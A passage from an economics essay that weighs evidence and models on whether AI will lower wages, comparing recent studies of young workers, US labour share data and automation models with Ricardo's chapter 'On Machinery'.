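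| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, but the effect is hard to interpret. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of the people now entering them. If employers are hiring fewer graduates for that reason, the adjustment correctly removes a decline that AI did not cause. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect. In occupations with few graduates, the most exposed jobs also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which counts against disrupted schooling as the full explanation.

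Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have proposed rising interest rates as another cause of the gap. Rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The adjustment in the table is a weak test of this explanation, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly through industries that produce goods. The timing is better evidence, since the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which a temporary squeeze on hiring would not explain.

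Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weaker hiring of junior staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, while Brynjolfsson's team used different data. Nobody has yet established which data give the better answer.

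A fourth objection, made by Morgan Frank and colleagues in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), is that the decline started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Exposed jobs for the young did boom during the pandemic and then decline, but by November 2022 they were back at about their relative position of 2018–2019, so the later fall is more than the end of a boom. Still, few firms can have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within months of its release. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges in its *Canaries dashboard* that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part. A gap measured from November 2022 therefore probably overstates AI's effect.

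The sample may also exaggerate the change. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources give closely similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 points in both. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than other young workers. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the discrepancy.

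In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data. The first version's headline figure, a 13 per cent fall, came from such an estimate.

Other studies have found no harm. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that more exposed sectors of the American economy gained employment up to 2024. Neither result rules out a loss confined to beginners, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Both studies also use data from before most of the recent improvement in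 AI.

Young people in the United States are clearly finding it harder to enter office jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible part of the reason. Its share of the 19 per cent is unknown and could be well under half.

### Fewer jobs at the same pay

In the ADP data, employment has changed but pay has hardly moved, unlike in the weavers' decline. Inflation-adjusted base pay followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs at every age. Among people who stayed with the same firm, it grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, and the starting pay of young recruits had no clear relation to exposure. These figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the highly paid exposed occupations.

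Employment of young software developers has fallen sharply, and for a time their base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers. Autor and Thompson had instead expected lower pay and possibly more jobs for junior software engineers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing both expert and easy tasks, with opposite effects on pay, or that employers are slow to adjust pay. Another possibility is that firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise average pay without anyone getting a rise.

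Wicksell's answer to Ricardo relied on falling wages to bring dismissed workers back into jobs. If pay is merely slow to adjust, that process cannot start until wages fall, and the people who would have filled the missing jobs have to look elsewhere. The payroll records do not cover people whom no firm in the sample hires, so the study's pay figures would not reflect any earnings they lost.

### The labour share and real wages

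National statistics include those people, wherever they found work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers outside farming received 52.8 per cent of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour grew by 2.2 per cent. Hourly pay, including benefits, rose by 3.7 per cent, but consumer prices rose slightly more, so real hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent.

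Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, while the labour cost per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 per cent. Unless output prices fell as fast, the labour share fell again.

The labour share is a poor guide to wages, so these numbers support Ricardo less than they seem to. In the last quarter of 2025 the share was 53.8 per cent, also a record low at the time, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that real hourly pay had risen by 1.3 per cent over the year.

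The labour share can also fall without any new machine, if firms raise their prices faster than their wages. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8 per cent, while labour cost per unit rose by 0.4 per cent. Automation could have contributed to that, but so could weaker competition or a surge in demand. Brynjolfsson described a falling labour share in *The Turing Trap* before ChatGPT existed.

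Real wages have a different weakness as a measure of technology's effect on workers. They fall when food or fuel becomes more expensive, and the average rises if firms hire fewer low-paid beginners.

Hours worked rose by 0.2 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and real hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent, so workers as a group could buy about 0.1 per cent more than a year earlier. Output rose by 2.5 per cent. This combination resembles Ricardo's example of the farmer's horses more than his £20,000 example, in which output fell.

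Even so, the comparison cannot confirm his argument, because he compared workers' position after a machine arrives with what it would have been without the machine, and national totals record only what happened. A good year for wages would not refute him either, since he expected new savings to raise the demand for labour again in time. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not would come closer to a test, and several economists have tried it. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that is growing for other reasons may both buy AI and hire more people.

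## Models in which machines can do all the work

Nobody has data on an economy in which machines can do every task, so economists study it with models. Models also let them compare workers' pay with and without a machine, which they cannot do with national totals. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task humans can.

### A worked example

Suppose production takes many equally important tasks and machines can do a fraction *a* of them. Firms spread their capital, K, evenly over the automated tasks and their workers, L, evenly over the rest. Total output, Y, is

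Y = (K/a)^a × (L/(1 − a))^(1 − a)

Here K/a is the capital working on each automated task and L/(1 − a) is the labour working on each remaining task. Workers receive the fraction 1 − a of output, so the labour share falls as fast as automation spreads. The wage is that share multiplied by output per worker. In the table, L is 1, and one unit of capital does as much in an automated task as one unit of labour.

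| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 10 | 3.7 | 70% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 10 | 7.8 | 40% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 11.0 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 100 | 87.3 | 10% | 8.7 |
| All | 10 | 11 | 9% | 1.0 |
| All | 100 | 101 | 1% | 1.0 |

As the share of tasks automated rises from 30 to 60 per cent, output more than doubles, so the wage rises even though labour's share of output falls. At 90 per cent, all the workers are competing for the remaining tenth of the tasks, and the wage is almost two-thirds lower than at 60 per cent.

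Ten times as much capital then lifts the wage from 1.1 to 8.7. Ricardo expected new saving to compensate workers in this way, and it happens here with the labour share still at 10 per cent. But extra capital helps workers only while they have tasks that capital cannot do. Once machines can do everything, Ricardo's premise that machines need people no longer holds. Output is K + L, and the wage is 1 however much capital there is. That wage is low, but some demand for labour remains, contrary to Ricardo's prediction in his 1821 letter, because a worker can still produce something that somebody will pay for.

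### The race between automation and investment

The example is a simple case of a model by Korinek and Suh (2024), two economists at the University of Virginia. Their paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do the task. Adding a column of numbers takes almost none, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a great deal. As computers improve, machines can do increasingly complex tasks.

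New kinds of job do not protect workers from automation in this model, because Korinek and Suh treat a new job as a new combination of old elementary tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, consists of deciding what you want, typing, and reading and judging the result. In the long run, this assumption rules out the new tasks in which Acemoglu and Johnson put most of their hope.

Wages can collapse well before machines do everything. Labour stays scarce only while the automated fraction of tasks is below K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. If K is 10 and L is 1, that threshold is 91 per cent. Above it, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people go back to work that machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. Korinek and Suh also assume that one task is a poor substitute for another, which makes the fall more sudden.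 In one of their illustrations, wages rise until machines do about four-fifths of the tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent.

Investment works in the other direction. Automation raises the return on capital, so people save and invest more, and the additional capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some will always remain, and what happens to wages depends on how fast machines take them over. With the values Korinek and Suh use for their simulations, their formulas give these long-run results:

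| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Up to 9 per cent a year, faster automation is better for workers. Beyond that, investment cannot keep up. At 12 per cent a year, output grows by 18 per cent and wages by 12 per cent, so pay rises for ever while the labour share shrinks towards zero. (Korinek and Suh state that the labour share rises to one in this case, but their own growth rates imply the opposite.)

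If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, which is plausible because the brain's computing power is finite, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where machines take 20 years to reach the limit, wages rise slightly at first but collapse before the 20 years are up. When machines take five years, wages collapse after about three. Output then grows by 18 per cent a year, while the wage stays at a little over a third of its starting level.

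Another simulation is closer to Ricardo's view that the harm might pass. AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then begin to recover in about the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

Korinek and Suh also consider a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If its owners receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even when machines take over only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. Automating research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises the return on everything, including labour.

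Korinek has since become more definite about the outcome. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a December 2025 workshop lecture, he said that many workers may gain at first, but that if AI reaches full AGI, the negative effects will very likely outweigh the positive ones. He said that no "economic law" makes new technologies create jobs, and that they did so for two centuries because workers were the scarce factor. He also advised watching wages more than the number of jobs, since over time wages fall until employers hire everyone who wants to work.

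This is close to Ricardo's argument, but Korinek does not attribute it to him. The lecture mentions Malthus but not Ricardo, who is also absent from the literature review in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*.

### What limits a wage

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would determine pay in such an economy. He defines AGI as knowing how to do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes work that is essential to growth, such as producing food and energy, from work that is not, such as crafts and hospitality. In his model, machines eventually take on every kind of essential work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Machines may leave some of the inessential work entirely to people.

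In both kinds of work, a wage cannot exceed the value of the computing needed to do the same job. If the computing that could replace an hour of a designer's work would earn $5 in its next best use, no firm will pay the designer more than $5 an hour. The wage stays above zero because a person who does the work frees that computing for other uses, but it no longer rises with output. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10^54. All human brains together would then supply almost none of the world's computing power, and labour's share of income would be close to zero.

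Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could leave, set up an economy without AI and produce what they used to produce.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy where computers do no work. In the worked example, the guarantee holds because the wage is 1 both with no automation and with full automation. But people who earned 3.1 when machines did 60 per cent of the tasks would have lost two-thirds of their pay. The guarantee also applies only to total wages. Pay for a particular skill drops when machines become able to do the last task that only people with that skill could do. And if land or energy is scarce, the guarantee fails, because people leaving to start their own economy would have to compete with the machines for it.

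### A smaller share of a larger total

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell argues that economists agree on less than they seem to. Almost any model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce the labour share. The wage depends on both, so it could rise or fall.

Trammell gives simple formulas for economies in which machines can produce everything without people. The next table applies three of these formulas to an economy with one unit of labour as capital grows from 100 to 10,000 units.

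| Type of economy | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines still make workers somewhat more productive | 11 → 101 | 9% → 1% |
| Machines and workers are interchangeable | 1 → 1 | 1% → 0.01% |
| Interchangeable, and a resource is scarce | 0.05 → 0.005 | 0.5% → 0.005% |

In the first row, wages rise ninefold while the labour share falls to a ninth of what it was. Wages fall only when land or energy is scarce, because each additional robot then leaves less of it for human workers to use.

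People often ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that in such an economy a kilowatt-hour could produce many valuable things, so its owner could charge a lot for it. The worry makes sense for a single trade, where many new robots lower the price of what the trade sells. It applies to the whole economy only if something else is scarce.

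Trammell also describes how workers could lose even if no resource is scarce. Suppose investors can put capital either into a fully automated sector or into tools for workers. If the automated sector becomes more productive, they move capital there until both uses earn the same return, which leaves workers with fewer tools. In a simple version of his formula, doubling the automated sector's productivity halves the wage, however much capital the economy has. This model is the closest of these to Ricardo's £20,000 example, in which the owner also moves capital out of the use that employs people. Better tools for workers can prevent the fall in wages, and wages rise if those tools improve as fast as the automated sector does.

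Trammell also disputes the low final wage in Korinek and Suh's simulations. They make workers and machines interchangeable while keeping the rest of the economy the same, but this can be done in many ways, each of which gives a different final wage. He says Korinek confirmed to him that there was no particular reason for the one they chose. Trammell suggests thinking of robots as additional people. A larger population with proportionally more equipment earns about the same wages as before, so full automation might leave wages unchanged. Wages would rise if robots took a lot of capital to build compared with ordinary equipment, and fall if they took little.

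The criticism does not affect the logic of the race between automation and investment, but it means that the size of the final collapse in the simulations is not a forecast.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists answer fears about AGI with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, from his chapter on foreign trade. It holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each specialises in the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods. By the same logic, people would still have something to sell to machines that were better at every job.

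Comparative advantage can ensure that people have work, but it does not establish what they would earn. Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour and can either write or check 100 reports in that hour. A person can write one or check ten. The person has a comparative advantage in checking and will always find work doing it. But nobody will pay more than one cent to have a report checked, because a machine can do it for that price, so the person earns at most ten cents an hour.

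Matthew Barnett (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy enough food. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, explain that the theory misses this because trade theorists treat a country's workers as given and do not usually ask whether their earnings cover the cost of keeping them alive.

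Restrepo adds that people might not keep even the work they specialise in. If only people did some essential kind of work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and this would limit economic growth. It would then be worth using machines for that work too.

Barnett forecasts about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. He thinks that in the short run, copies of an AGI could multiply much faster than the factories and railways they need to work with, which would make labour abundant. Faster innovation might outweigh this for many years. But innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, land and energy will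 be the scarce factors, and more machines will mean lower wages.

Barnett notes that AGI would remove the subsistence floor on which Samuelson's defence of Ricardo relied. If the population shrank, machines would do the work, so wages could fall to the cost of running a machine. He does not predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

Barnett commented under Trammell's post that he and Trammell had identified almost the same conditions. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to scarce resources. Trammell notes that natural resources account for only a small share of income today, so crowding should have little effect unless the economy changes greatly. Barnett expects it eventually will. He says his odds are guesses, and the argument from physical limits supports his longer forecast much better than his 20-year one.

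### Goods valued because a person made them

The economist Alex Imas argues that demand will shift towards goods and services that people value because a person made or provided them. Ricardo made a similar point about landlords who kept servants.

If Imas is right, wages need not stop growing. Suppose people always spend a tenth of the economy's income on things that only a person can supply. Workers would then receive a tenth of a growing total, and their pay would rise as fast as output. Restrepo's limit on wages would not apply, because no amount of computing could replace what customers were paying for.

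Restrepo doubts that much work needs a human touch. He imagines an AI that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist. In his model, enough computing can make up for the missing human touch.

Korinek and Juelfs make a more detailed objection about what they call "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges. For these jobs to survive, customers must be able to tell a person from a machine, and a good enough robot priest might pass for human. Customers must also prefer the person even when the machine is better, and that preference is hard to defend if the machine makes fairer judgments in court. And people must receive enough of the economy's income, from wages or capital, to pay for one another's services.

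The objection about preferring inferior work is weaker for the goods Imas has in mind than for judges. A defendant wants a correct verdict, but someone who buys a handmade bowl may care more about who made it than about how well it works. People still watch human chess players although computers have been stronger for decades.

The condition about income is harder to meet. Korinek and Juelfs point out that an economy could use its entire output to build more machines, with no human customers. A tenth of what people spend is a tenth of output only if people receive and spend the value of all output. There must also be enough of these jobs. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which somebody has to switch the machines on every morning. Labour is then essential, but the job requires very few people and almost anyone could do it, so the wage can still be below subsistence.

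### Krugman, Imas and Kulveit on what Ricardo meant

In June 2026 two discussions of AI appealed to "On Machinery" directly. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, the Nobel laureate economist Paul Krugman (2026) reads the chapter as a description of "capital-biased technological change", which raises demand for capital and lowers demand for labour, other things equal. He says Ricardo realised that a strong bias of this kind can reduce wages even as it raises GDP.

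The move from 60 to 90 per cent automation in the worked example fits Krugman's description, since output rises from 7.8 to 11 while the wage falls from 3.1 to 1.1. But it fits Ricardo's case of the horses much better than his £20,000 example, in which output falls.

Krugman does not conclude that AI will do the same. He writes that he is "somewhat less pessimistic" than a few months earlier about technology's effect on capital and labour, or at least more sceptical of the extreme scenarios. He has become more worried that AI may reduce the reward for many traditionally valuable skills, a possibility Ricardo did not discuss.

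The same month, Imas told people who write essays about AI replacing people to read "On Machinery". Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, answered that the essay at issue was about owners losing their property and power, which is a different question.

That essay, *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, assumes that AI can do all work better and more cheaply than people. Workers lose their jobs early on, and the rest is about people who hope that shares in AI companies will protect them. Shareholders rely on the state to enforce their claims. States now have a reason to respect property, because people work and invest less if they expect the state to take the proceeds. Machines that obey orders would keep working whoever owned them, so a government in a war for survival could seize the companies without losing production. Later, governments that left decisions to faster machines would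 defeat those that did not, until officials had no real power either.

Kulveit is right that Ricardo's chapter does not address this. Ricardo asked how machinery affects the division of income between workers and owners, and he took the owners' property for granted. Even in his letter about machines that do all the work, the capitalists keep what they own. No model of wages can test the essay's claim that the rich have little political power of their own, because that claim is about politics.

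Imas's advice still applies to the essay's starting assumption. The essay says that an economy in which people keep productive niches might outperform one run by AI alone, for reasons of "Ricardian comparative advantage", and calls for a rigorous argument for this. Comparative advantage alone would not be enough. The person who earns ten cents an hour checking reports has a niche, but a government that took their property would lose almost no output.
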